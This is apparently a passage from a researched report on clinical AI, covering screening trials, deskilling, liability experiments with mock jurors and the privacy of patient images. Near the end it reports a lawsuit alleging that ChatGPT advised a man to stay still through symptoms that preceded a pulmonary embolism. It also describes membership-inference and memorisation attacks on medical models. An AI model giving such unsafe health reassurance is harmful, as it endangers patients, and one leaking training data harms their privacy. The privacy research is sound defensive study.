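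The 80.5% figure needs careful interpretation. According to Sánchez, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If all 1.4 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next round, interval cancers should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000, but they fell by about 0.2. The next screening would presumably have found many of the others, and finding those sooner is often good for the woman. Some may never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so we can't tell from it how many of each there were.

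At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, so the AI group broadly kept to the physician-in-the-loop rule. The software replaced the second reader for most women and determined which women still got one. This transferred real authority to the software, but much less than in a system that closes normal cases by itself.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a separate study, reports that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that ordinary screening had found. About 13% scored lower. If the same was true in Sweden, about 8 of every 64 cancers found in the AI group depended on a single radiologist spotting them on a mammogram that the software had scored as less suspicious. If the software had cleared all the lower-scoring mammograms without a radiologist, those cancers would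 have been missed. A stricter cut-off would leave more examinations to radiologists and miss fewer cancers.

MASAI is compatible with the experiments on automation bias. Radiologists may well have deferred too much when the software was wrong, but it was wrong about few women, and the radiologists gained more from its correct flags than they lost from its errors. The trial therefore supports this combination of software and radiologist, but it does not show that radiologists are good at catching the software's errors, because nobody compared how often they found a cancer in a low-scoring mammogram with how often they would have found it unaided. Gommers, quoted in AJMC, concludes that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload and free them for other clinical work.

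### Deskilling

A radiologist can catch the software's mistakes only if she can still read a scan without it. *Deskilling* is the loss of that unaided ability through reliance on a system. Evidence of deskilling comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark them on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

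Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

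The study was observational, so another change could explain the fall in detection. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, criticises the lack of data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. This could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good quarter is followed by a more ordinary one.

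In the study's second period, the detection rate in examinations *with* AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same centres had reached before they had AI. An earlier trial found that this product raised detection by about a fifth, which would have meant a rate of about 34%. Either the doctors had become worse even with help, or the patients and working conditions had changed. The second explanation would account for part of the fall without any deskilling. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything.

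The clinical harm is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per examination hardly changed, and doctors found 6 cancers before and 8 after.

A Norwegian trial has since found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it, raising their rate from 31.9% to 39.5%. After its removal their rate was 36.3%, which was about the same as before AI once adjusted for differences between patients.

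The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it permanently. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had kept their skill but become less attentive, perhaps because they were used to waiting for the AI to mark something. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

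The Polish situation is more relevant to patients. Hospitals seldom give up AI permanently, but software sometimes fails for a few hours, and a doctor who has relaxed her attention will miss things during that time. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. Its figures for experienced doctors are statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

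A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), followed a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, it found no decline in adenoma detection in examinations without AI, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. Three years of practice could have hidden some deskilling, since doctors tend to improve anyway.

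In a letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), two researchers point out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that AI draws doctors' attention to tiny, mostly harmless growths and away from serious ones. The study matched the two groups of patients but did not randomise them, so patients at higher risk may still have ended up in the rooms without AI. If the letter is right, doctors could keep their unaided skill and still give worse care when the software is on.

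### Designs that could make review work

If a radiologist records her conclusion before she sees the software's output, the output can't influence her first reading. In the example, the pair would again miss only 2 of the 100 cancers, provided she then accepts the software's correct flags and never drops a recorded suspicion just because the software found nothing.

The best evidence for this order comes from ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. Adding the AI this way gave better results than conventional reading. The study did not compare it with showing radiologists the AI's result first, so the advantage of the order itself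 is still only a good inference.

Having radiologists read each mammogram before they see the AI output takes more time and gives up the reduction in reading that MASAI achieved. It also does not prevent them from deferring to the AI afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reconsidered them after seeing AI output. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. A record of the first reading at least makes such changes visible later, and it may also influence jurors if a missed cancer leads to a court case.

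*Showing uncertainty* has much less evidence behind it. It is meant to make a radiologist who sees "55% likely" check more carefully than one who sees "cancer". Sánchez cites a review of safeguards for language models that recommends displaying uncertainty explicitly, but this recommendation doesn't show that radiologists catch more errors as a result. The list of five diagnoses in Spitzer's experiment was one way of showing uncertainty, and agreement with wrong answers was highest when it was used. MASAI had more success using a graded score to decide how many people should read a mammogram. Hospitals may benefit more from using uncertainty to allocate radiologists' attention than from displaying it on the screen.

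More time should help, because nobody can check a scan she has barely looked at. Greengrass (2026), reviewing the psychology in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, reports that people can keep only four or five items in mind at once, lose them within 10 to 20 seconds unless they rehearse them, and reason worse under pressure. These findings give reason to expect rushed reviewers to defer more, but they don't come from experiments on AI review. Time alone is clearly not enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case. But a department that saves 44% of its readings could use some of that time to read the rest more slowly, if its managers do not use it all to scan more patients.

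Sánchez proposes that hospitals audit how often clinicians override the software, but says nobody has yet validated this as a measure of safety. Such an audit would work better for flags than for clear results. In the example of 10,000 scans, 495 of the 585 flags are wrong, so a radiologist who hardly ever rejects one stands out quickly. But only 10 of the 9,415 clear results are wrong, so an audit could easily miss the difference between a perfect reviewer, who would override 10, and a reviewer who never looked, who would override none.

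To measure how often radiologists defer to the software when it marks a scan clear, a hospital would have to add scans with known answers to the ordinary worklist. Suppose it used 50 old scans of cancers that the software had missed. The careful radiologist in the example would find about 40, and the one who defers 80% of the time would find about 8. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The hospital would need a way to remove the test cases before anyone tried to contact the fictitious patients, and reading them would take some of the radiologists' time.

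An audit also has to cover the software. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the company Epic to warn of sepsis. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians responded to the alerts one patient at a time, so they had no good way to see the overall pattern.

Regular practice without AI is the usual remedy for deskilling, and The Decoder reports that experts called for it after the Polish study. The evidence for it is mixed. Doctors in the Japanese hospital and the Polish study all worked both with and without AI. Unaided detection held up in the Japanese hospital but fell among the Polish doctors, so having some days without AI is evidently not enough by itself.

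Practising without AI on patients also puts them at risk, because the software might have found their cancer. In Norway, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before they had it. Radiologists, unlike doctors who perform colonoscopies, can practise on stored scans whose outcome the hospital already knows. Reading such scans without the software for an hour a month would put no patient at risk. The hospital could also measure how many cancers each radiologist finds alone, which it needs to know to estimate her value as a reviewer.

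## Who is blamed when a diagnosis is missed?

A radiologist who misses a cancer may have to defend her reading in court, and the patient's lawyer will want to know what the software found. If it marked the tumour and she dismissed the mark, the jury will probably hear about it. Researchers have begun to measure how much this hurts her defence by asking mock jurors for a verdict on an invented case.

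### The same mistake with and without AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the main experiment in NEJM AI in 2025. They asked 652 American adults about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and another 682 about one who missed a lung cancer. The first patient suffered irreversible brain damage and the second died. Each participant answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

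The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the story, and in all of them the radiologist missed the same abnormality. One version had no AI. In the others, the AI either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient in each version.

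| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of jurors siding with the patient was higher than with no AI, by about 17 percentage points for the bleed (p = 0.01) and 13 or 14 for the cancer (p = 0.04). When the AI missed the abnormality too, that share was not significantly lower than with no AI (p = 0.33 and 0.77), according to Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

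Telling participants about the AI's error rates made a large difference in the bleed case. When they learned that the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) was 50%, there was no longer a significant penalty compared with using no AI. Learning that the false omission rate (the share of all-clears that are wrong) was 1% cut the share siding with the patient from 50% to 34%. Each group had about 130 people, so chance is unlikely to explain either change.

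For the cancer, the error rates lowered the figures by only 6 and 7 points, which chance could easily produce in groups of about 136. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that the error rates "clearly reduced the perceived liability". That is true of the bleed, but the cancer result is too uncertain for a defence lawyer to rely on.

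### Why a correct flag counts against her

The experiment can't distinguish between two explanations for how jurors assigned blame. Bernstein thinks that people often treat AI as magic and assume it gets everything right, in which case jurors were making a mistake that the error rates corrected. But jurors may have reasoned sensibly, because a radiologist who overlooks a spot that software has marked has less of an excuse than one who overlooks it unaided. A high false discovery rate would reduce the blame under this explanation too, because a warning that is wrong half the time is weak evidence.

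Hindsight makes her position worse under either explanation. The participants knew that the flag was right, but the radiologist had to judge it without knowing, and many of the flags she sees may be false. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist who missed it. Software can now point out the abnormality, and *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the stored images, so a lawyer could show the jury the mark itself.

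The error rates can mislead jurors as well. A low false omission rate means little when few patients have the disease, as with the cancer scans earlier. But a rate of 1% could lead jurors to think that the software hardly ever misses anything, and so that a bleed it missed must have been nearly invisible. They would learn more about how hard the bleed was to see from the software's sensitivity, or from asking several radiologists to read the scan without knowing the outcome.

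The false discovery rate also varies between groups of patients, and was 85% in one earlier example and 33% in the other. If a radiologist is sued, her lawyer would want the jury to hear the higher figure, and the patient's lawyer the lower. She therefore needs her hospital to have measured the rate among patients like the one suing her. If it never did, she may have to rely on the manufacturer's figures from elsewhere.

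### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026, Bernstein's team published a follow-up in Nature Health that tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. In its scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at the emergency department with signs of a stroke. Before giving a drug that can make bleeding worse, the doctors order a CT scan to check for a brain bleed. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

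*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment with 282 participants. Half read that a radiologist examined a scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The others read that the radiologist examined it twice, first without the AI and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. In the first group, 106 of 142 people (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the second, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0002).

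The 53% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier study when no AI was used, so the second reading seems to remove roughly the whole penalty. The comparison is loose, however, because the two studies had different participants. In the second version of the follow-up, the radiologist also both spent more effort and formed an opinion before seeing the flag, and jurors might reward either. A third group, in which the radiologist looked twice but only after the flag, would have helped to separate the two effects.

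Both radiologists missed the same bleed, with the same result for the patient. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants were told to judge them by the care and skill that radiologists ordinarily use. By that standard, it is reasonable to give some credit for a more careful procedure. The credit might not last, because if reading twice became routine, jurors would probably stop seeing it as extra care and start to see a single reading as careless.

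For now, the procedure that best protects the radiologist's independence also seems to protect her in court. But if she noted a suspicious spot on the first reading and dropped it because the software had not marked it, the record of that reading would be excellent evidence for the patient. Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that the procedure takes longer, and leaves each practice to weigh the time against the legal risk.

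### Perceived control

Mock jurors in these experiments could blame only the radiologist, not the company that made the software or the hospital that bought it. The results therefore show how harshly people judge the radiologist, but not how they would divide the blame among all three.

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue in their 2025 JAMA Health Forum commentary that people see the physician as controlling how AI is used, and therefore assign her more responsibility than she deserves. In the research they cite, people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, healthcare organisations or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

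The argument depends on the difference between how much control people think the radiologist has and how much she actually has. The woman with the cough can easily picture a radiologist looking at a marked nodule and deciding to ignore it, but not an engineer who set the threshold for marking nodules three years earlier, or a manager who added 20 scans to the day's list. The radiologist also made the last decision before the harm, so people can easily imagine how things would have gone if she had decided differently.

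Blaming the radiologist is partly justified, because she can reject the AI's mark, but she often lacks the information to decide when she should. Myers reports that doctors say the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and that they can't tell when or why. In McCombs School of Business's *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), he compares them to pilots who have to design the aircraft while flying it. The comparison is exaggerated, because nobody asks radiologists to write the software, but they do have to work out its weaknesses on the job.

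Patil and colleagues want hospitals to take over some of the work of evaluating the AI's output. A hospital would give doctors checklists, record patients' outcomes, and report back on where the software tends to fail. Doctors would also practise in simulations. These proposals would give radiologists more of the control that people already think they have. The commentary presents no experiment of its own. A jury might also be even less forgiving of a radiologist who had received this help.

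*Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of radiologists thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for a bad outcome involving AI. Another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

### Following the advice and rejecting it

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) compared physicians who followed AI advice with physicians who rejected it. In March 2020, a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults read about a treatment decision in which a physician chose the dose of a chemotherapy drug for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The physician either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version.

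Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher score means less blame.

| | Physician followed the AI | Physician rejected the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended the standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| AI recommended the unusual dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Physicians who followed the AI scored higher in both rows. In the second row, participants judged the physician who accepted the unusual dose slightly more leniently than the one who rejected it and gave the standard dose. This is the more surprising result, because malpractice law has traditionally favoured standard care and legal scholars had warned that accepting unusual AI advice would increase a doctor's liability.

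Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 people, about a third, for failing comprehension questions about the story. The results were much the same with them included. A larger concern is that the data are from 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, and opinions about AI have surely changed since.

The mock trials and the experiment show that radiologists can be blamed whether they agree with an AI or overrule it. At least half of the mock jurors sided with the patient even when the radiologist had agreed with an AI that wrongly cleared the scan, and they judged the radiologist more harshly for rejecting a correct flag. None of these studies tested a radiologist who accepted a false flag and sent a healthy patient for a biopsy that collapsed a lung, but jurors might judge that harshly too.

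AI may still lower her overall legal risk, despite the heavier penalty for each correct flag she dismisses, because she should also miss fewer cancers. In the example of 100 cancers, she misses 20 on her own. If all 20 patients sued and juries voted like the participants, she would lose about 13 cases. If she used the software, missed 2 cancers that it also missed, and wrongly dismissed 9 of its 90 correct flags, she would lose about 8. She would have to dismiss about 15 correct flags before the software made her worse off.

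Tobia and colleagues make the same distinction between the chance of harm and the chance of liability once harm has occurred. But this distinction will not comfort a radiologist looking at a particular flag, because the software is already installed and she only has to decide whether to overrule it this time.

### Extra scans and the freedom to override

The doctor can often avoid the decision by ordering another test. Doctors call this *defensive medicine*, meaning care given mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Bernstein raises it as a concern in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), because follow-up scans cost money and make patients anxious.

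Suppose that, without any fear of lawsuits, the radiologist would reject all 495 false flags and 9 correct ones. If she instead orders a follow-up scan for all 504 patients, she finds 9cancers, or one for every 56 scans. Some doctors would call this good medicine and others a waste, and the answer depends on the patient and the spot. Ordering the scans is much more clearly in her own legal interest, because patients seldom sue over an unnecessary scan.

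Nobody seems to have measured how much defensive medicine AI causes, but a small experiment by Bernstein's team gives some indication. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, six radiologists decided whether patients needed a CT scan after a chest X-ray. When the AI wrongly flagged an X-ray, they asked for an unnecessary CT scan in 86.0% of readings if they believed the AI's result would stay on file and in 80.5% if they believed it would not, compared with 51.4% without AI. Keeping the result on file therefore doesn't explain most of the increase, which is more likely due to automation bias. The 5.5-point difference between the two AI conditions is what we would expect if radiologists were thinking about who might read the file later.

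When an AI flags a possible brain bleed, there may not be time for another test, and accepting the flag is not a safe default. Most strokes come from a blocked artery, which doctors may treat with a drug that dissolves the clot. If the radiologist doubts a false flag but reports a possible bleed to protect herself, the patient may not receive the drug in time and may never recover the use of an arm, and he could also sue over that.

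The World Medical Association gives the physician final authority over every output. Nothing in these experiments formally takes that authority away, but using it becomes legally riskier. When a physician correctly overrules a false flag, no jury hears about it, so the only overrulings that reach a court are those that went wrong. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". They would still have this incentive even if their hospital promised never to penalise them for overruling the software.

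It is uncertain how strongly radiologists respond to the incentive. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with software that flags possible brain bleeds. Only two (3.1%) said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. These radiologists don't sound intimidated by the software, but the survey asked about trust. A radiologist who is sure a flag is false may still hedge in her report because she doubts a jury would believe her.

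### From a vignette to a courtroom

Real trials differ from these experiments in ways that could make a verdict against the radiologist more or less likely. Participants read a short description, while jurors hear days of testimony from expert witnesses on both sides and may see the scan. Participants also decided only whether the radiologist had met her duty, but a patient must also prove that the mistake caused the harm, which is often the hardest part of a cancer case.

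Participants in the mock trials answered alone, but real jurors deliberate, which could enlarge the effect of an AI flag. If a jury of 12 adopted the view of its initial majority, the patient in the bleed case would win about 56% of trials without AI and about 92% when the AI had flagged the bleed. Deliberation could also shrink the effect if one juror asked how often the software was wrong and the others then gave the flag less weight.

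All the participants lived in the United States. In England, judges decide nearly all clinical negligence claims without a jury, and a judge who has heard many experts explain missed diagnoses may be less influenced by an AI flag. The size of the penalty could therefore be quite different elsewhere.

Most American malpractice claims settle before trial, but the experiments are still relevant to settlements because each side bargains with a likely verdict in mind. If a patient has a 56.3% chance of winning $1 million, the expected award is $563,000. At 72.9%, it is $729,000. A radiologist's insurer would have reason to offer more if it learned that the radiologist had ignored a flag, and less if it could show that half the flags were false.

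### Few real judgments

Experts told Bettelheim that there are few established precedents on how AI might change malpractice liability in a field like radiology. This is partly because settlements usually stay out of the public record and cases that go to court take years. Lawsuits also tend to lag behind the technology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes Berlin's study of Cook County, Illinois, which found that the first suit over ultrasound came more than 10 years after its introduction, compared with 8 years for CT and 4 for MRI.

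In one pending case over a delayed diagnosis, the defendant is a technology company rather than a clinician. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026), Winters alleges that ChatGPT advised him to stay at home and limit his movement when he had repeated dizzy spells. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it replied that this was probably not dangerous. He was soon hospitalised with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, which doctors reportedly linked to his lack of movement.

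OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is not a doctor, and that its terms of service rule out using it as a substitute for medical care. In the Alabama heart-screening case, the developer escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. No doctor reviewed the chatbot's answers to Winters, so if the court accepts a similar defence from OpenAI, he will have no physician to sue instead.

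## Can patient images be kept private?

Once a copy of a patient's scan reaches the wrong person, no court can reliably recall it, and the patient may never learn that it exists. Privacy therefore depends mostly on what hospitals and companies do with the image before that happens, and on how much it still reveals after her name is removed.

### Three uses of one scan

The CT scan of the woman with the cough can be used in three ways. Her hospital needs it to diagnose her. The hospital may also send it to an outside company whose software analyses it. Later, a company or research group may want to use it to train a new model, which probably won't help her. The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), and the EU's GDPR set different conditions for each use.

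| Use | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the scan for her care | The hospital needs no special permission | The hospital needs no consent, because professionals bound by secrecy may use health data for diagnosis |
| Sending it to a company that analyses it for the hospital | The company must sign a "business associate agreement" limiting what it does with the scan | The company must sign a similar contract, and extra safeguards apply if the scan leaves Europe |
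| Training a model | The hospital usually needs her written authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board, unless it de-identifies the scan | The developer needs her explicit consent or another legal basis, such as a law that permits research with safeguards, unless the scan is truly anonymous |

Most training relies on the exceptions in the last row. Under HIPAA, a hospital can de-identify a scan by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and "full-face photographs and any comparable images", provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA then no longer applies, and the hospital may share or sell the scan without telling the patient. It is unclear whether a head scan counts as a "comparable image". *Summary of the National Cancer Institute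 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that speakers raised this question.

The GDPR is stricter and treats data as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Replacing the patient's name with a code is not enough while the hospital keeps the key. But in September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a banking authority, that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to link them to anyone. The GDPR could therefore apply to coded scans at the hospital that sent them but not at the AI company that received them. The law may change again, because a package that would amend the GDPR was still before member states in June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

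A doctor who pastes a scan or a history into a general chatbot is sending it to an outside company. Large AI companies offer healthcare customers the contract that HIPAA requires, but an ordinary personal account does not come with one. Without it, the disclosure is unlawful even if the chatbot's answer helps the patient. Cropping out the name may not be enough, since a date, a hospital and a rare disease can together identify someone. Deleting the chat may not erase it. For several months in 2025, a US court required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. The BMJ's rule against entering identifying details into unapproved systems is therefore a good one. If the patient uploads the scan herself, HIPAA generally doesn't protect that copy, because the chatbot company is neither her healthcare provider nor its contractor.

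### What the European Health Data Space will change

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will mainly affect model training. It covers *secondary use* of health data for purposes that benefit society. The European Parliament's *European Health Data Space* (2025) lists research, innovation and patient safety among these purposes. The regulation permits secondary use for training medical AI but not for setting a person's insurance premium.

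A company that wants scans will apply to a health data access body, which SPMS (2025), the Portuguese health ministry's shared-services agency, describes as responsible for secure and reliable access. The applicant must show, among other things, that the data are necessary and proportionate, and fines for breaking the rules can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*. If the body approves, the company works on the data inside a secure computer system and may take out only anonymous results. heise online's *European Health Data Space enters into force* quotes the principle as bringing the questions to the data instead of moving the data.

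Under the EU's rules on secondary use of health data, nobody has to ask a patient before her images are used. She can opt out without giving a reason, although member states may make exceptions for some public purposes, and her opt-out does not affect permits already granted. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, these rules start to apply to most kinds of data in March 2029, and countries should be able to exchange medical images for patients' own care by March 2031.

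### How a scan identifies a person

The file that holds a scan begins with a *header*, which lists the patient's name, date of birth and hospital number. Software can delete these fields fairly easily, though some scanner manufacturers add extra fields that may repeat the same details. Text can also be part of the picture itself. Ultrasound machines, for instance, often print the patient's name in a corner, and deleting the header fields does not remove it.

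Even large organisations can overlook personal information in medical images. In 2017 Google and the US National Institutes of Health planned to publish 100,000 chest X-rays. Google cancelled the release two days beforehand, after the institutes warned that the images still contained personal information, according to *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2022).

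A head scan also records the shape of the face. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues photographed 84 volunteers who had had a head MRI (*Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, 2019). Face-recognition software ranked the correct scan as the best match to the photographs for 70 volunteers (83%) and among the top five matches for 80.

The commercial software has since improved, but its maker now restricts access. Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) therefore tested free software on 182 people in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants*. It matched 58–59% of them at best, compared with up to 98% for the commercial software in earlier work. Restricting access helps, but more than half is still a high rate for software that anyone can obtain.

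The task in these experiments was easier than it would often be in practice, because the software chose among 84 or 182 scans and the correct one was always included. The National Cancer Institute workshop distinguished this from the much harder task of starting with an unknown person's scan and searching for a matching face among everyone in the world. A stranger is therefore unlikely to identify the person in a random head scan, but an employer who suspects that a particular employee took part in a dementia study has a much better chance.

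Anatomy can identify a person even in a chest X-ray, which shows no face. Packhäuser and colleagues used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Their program could tell whether two X-rays came from the same person in 95.6% of 100,000 test pairs. When it searched for another X-ray of the same patient, the top result was correct 99.6% of the time. It relied largely on the shape of the lungs and ribs, and new diseases barely reduced its accuracy. One version still recognised 86% of pairs taken twelve years apart.

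The first of those figures is less alarming than it sounds because the program wrongly matched about 1.8% of pairs from different people. If someone compared one X-ray with 100,000 others, of which 5 showed the same patient, the program would report four or five correct matches and nearly 1,800 false ones. The search result is more worrying because only the best match counts. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026) cites later work in which searching remained accurate in a larger collection, with the best match correct 97.6% of the time among over a million X-rays.

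To identify a patient by matching two X-rays, an attacker needs one that is already linked to the patient's name. Hackers do obtain named health records. MIT News reports that the US health department recorded 747 breaches in 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people. An attacker with a named X-ray from such a breach could look for the same ribs in a "de-identified" collection and learn any diagnoses recorded with the matching images.

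The ability to identify patients from their scans can also protect them. In *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images*, Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida (2024) use it to match CT scans with lost or incorrect labels to the right patient. This could prevent a radiologist from reporting one person's tumour as another's.

### Skin and intimate photographs

A close-up of a single mole reveals very little about the patient's identity, but a photograph of a whole back may include a tattoo, a birthmark or a bedroom that a former partner would recognise. Doctors and patients often take these pictures on a phone, which may record the location and copy the picture to a personal online account. Cropping the picture and using a hospital app that doesn't save to the phone's photo album would prevent many of these leaks.

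Photographs of breasts or genitals are different because exposure is harmful even if no stranger can identify the patient. In 2023 hackers broke into Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania. When it refused to pay a ransom, they posted photographs of breast cancer patients undressed for radiotherapy. The network agreed in 2024 to pay $65 million to settle the resulting lawsuit.

De-identification law does not protect intimate photographs well, because its only test is whether someone can identify the patient. Hospitals could reasonably be stricter by taking these photographs only when care requires it, deleting them when it no longer does, and never using them for training without explicit consent.

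### Models that reproduce or reveal their training images

Synthetic images, which a generative model produces after training on real ones, can be copies of real patients' scans. Some researchers had hoped that sharing synthetic images would protect privacy because the patients in them do not exist. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, tested this with knee and brain MRI scans, CT scans of heart arteries and chest X-rays. On average, the models had memorised 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies of a real patient's. A version of the study appeared in Nature Biomedical Engineering in August 2025 (*Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, 2025).

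The second percentage is higher because a model can copy the same patient's image repeatedly. The X-ray model trained on 10,000 images and then produced 10,000 new ones. About 5,450 of the images it produced were copies of about 3,260 different originals.

"Copy" here includes rotated and slightly altered versions, and some of the knee scans kept the overall shape but lost the fine detail. The researchers also set the threshold so that about 5% of training images would have counted as copied even when compared with scans of other real patients. That 5% would account for only a small part of the 37.2%. The training sets were small, from 242 to 10,000 images, and larger ones reduced copying. Other kinds of image may be no safer. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the risk for synthetic skin images has not been measured.

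An ordinary diagnostic model doesn't generate images, but it can still reveal whose data it was trained on, because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured how well an attacker could use this difference to tell whether a particular patient's data was in the training set, an attack called *membership inference*. They used seven datasets and 200 models for each. On average the attack did little better than guessing, but for a few patients it was almost always right.

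Larger models exposed more patients. On a collection of 16,523 skin images, the smallest model made no patients vulnerable to a near-perfect attack, while the largest exposed about one image in ten. Unusual patients were at greater risk. In a mammography dataset, images that radiologists had rated suspicious for cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% as in the whole collection, although the model was trained only to assess breast density.

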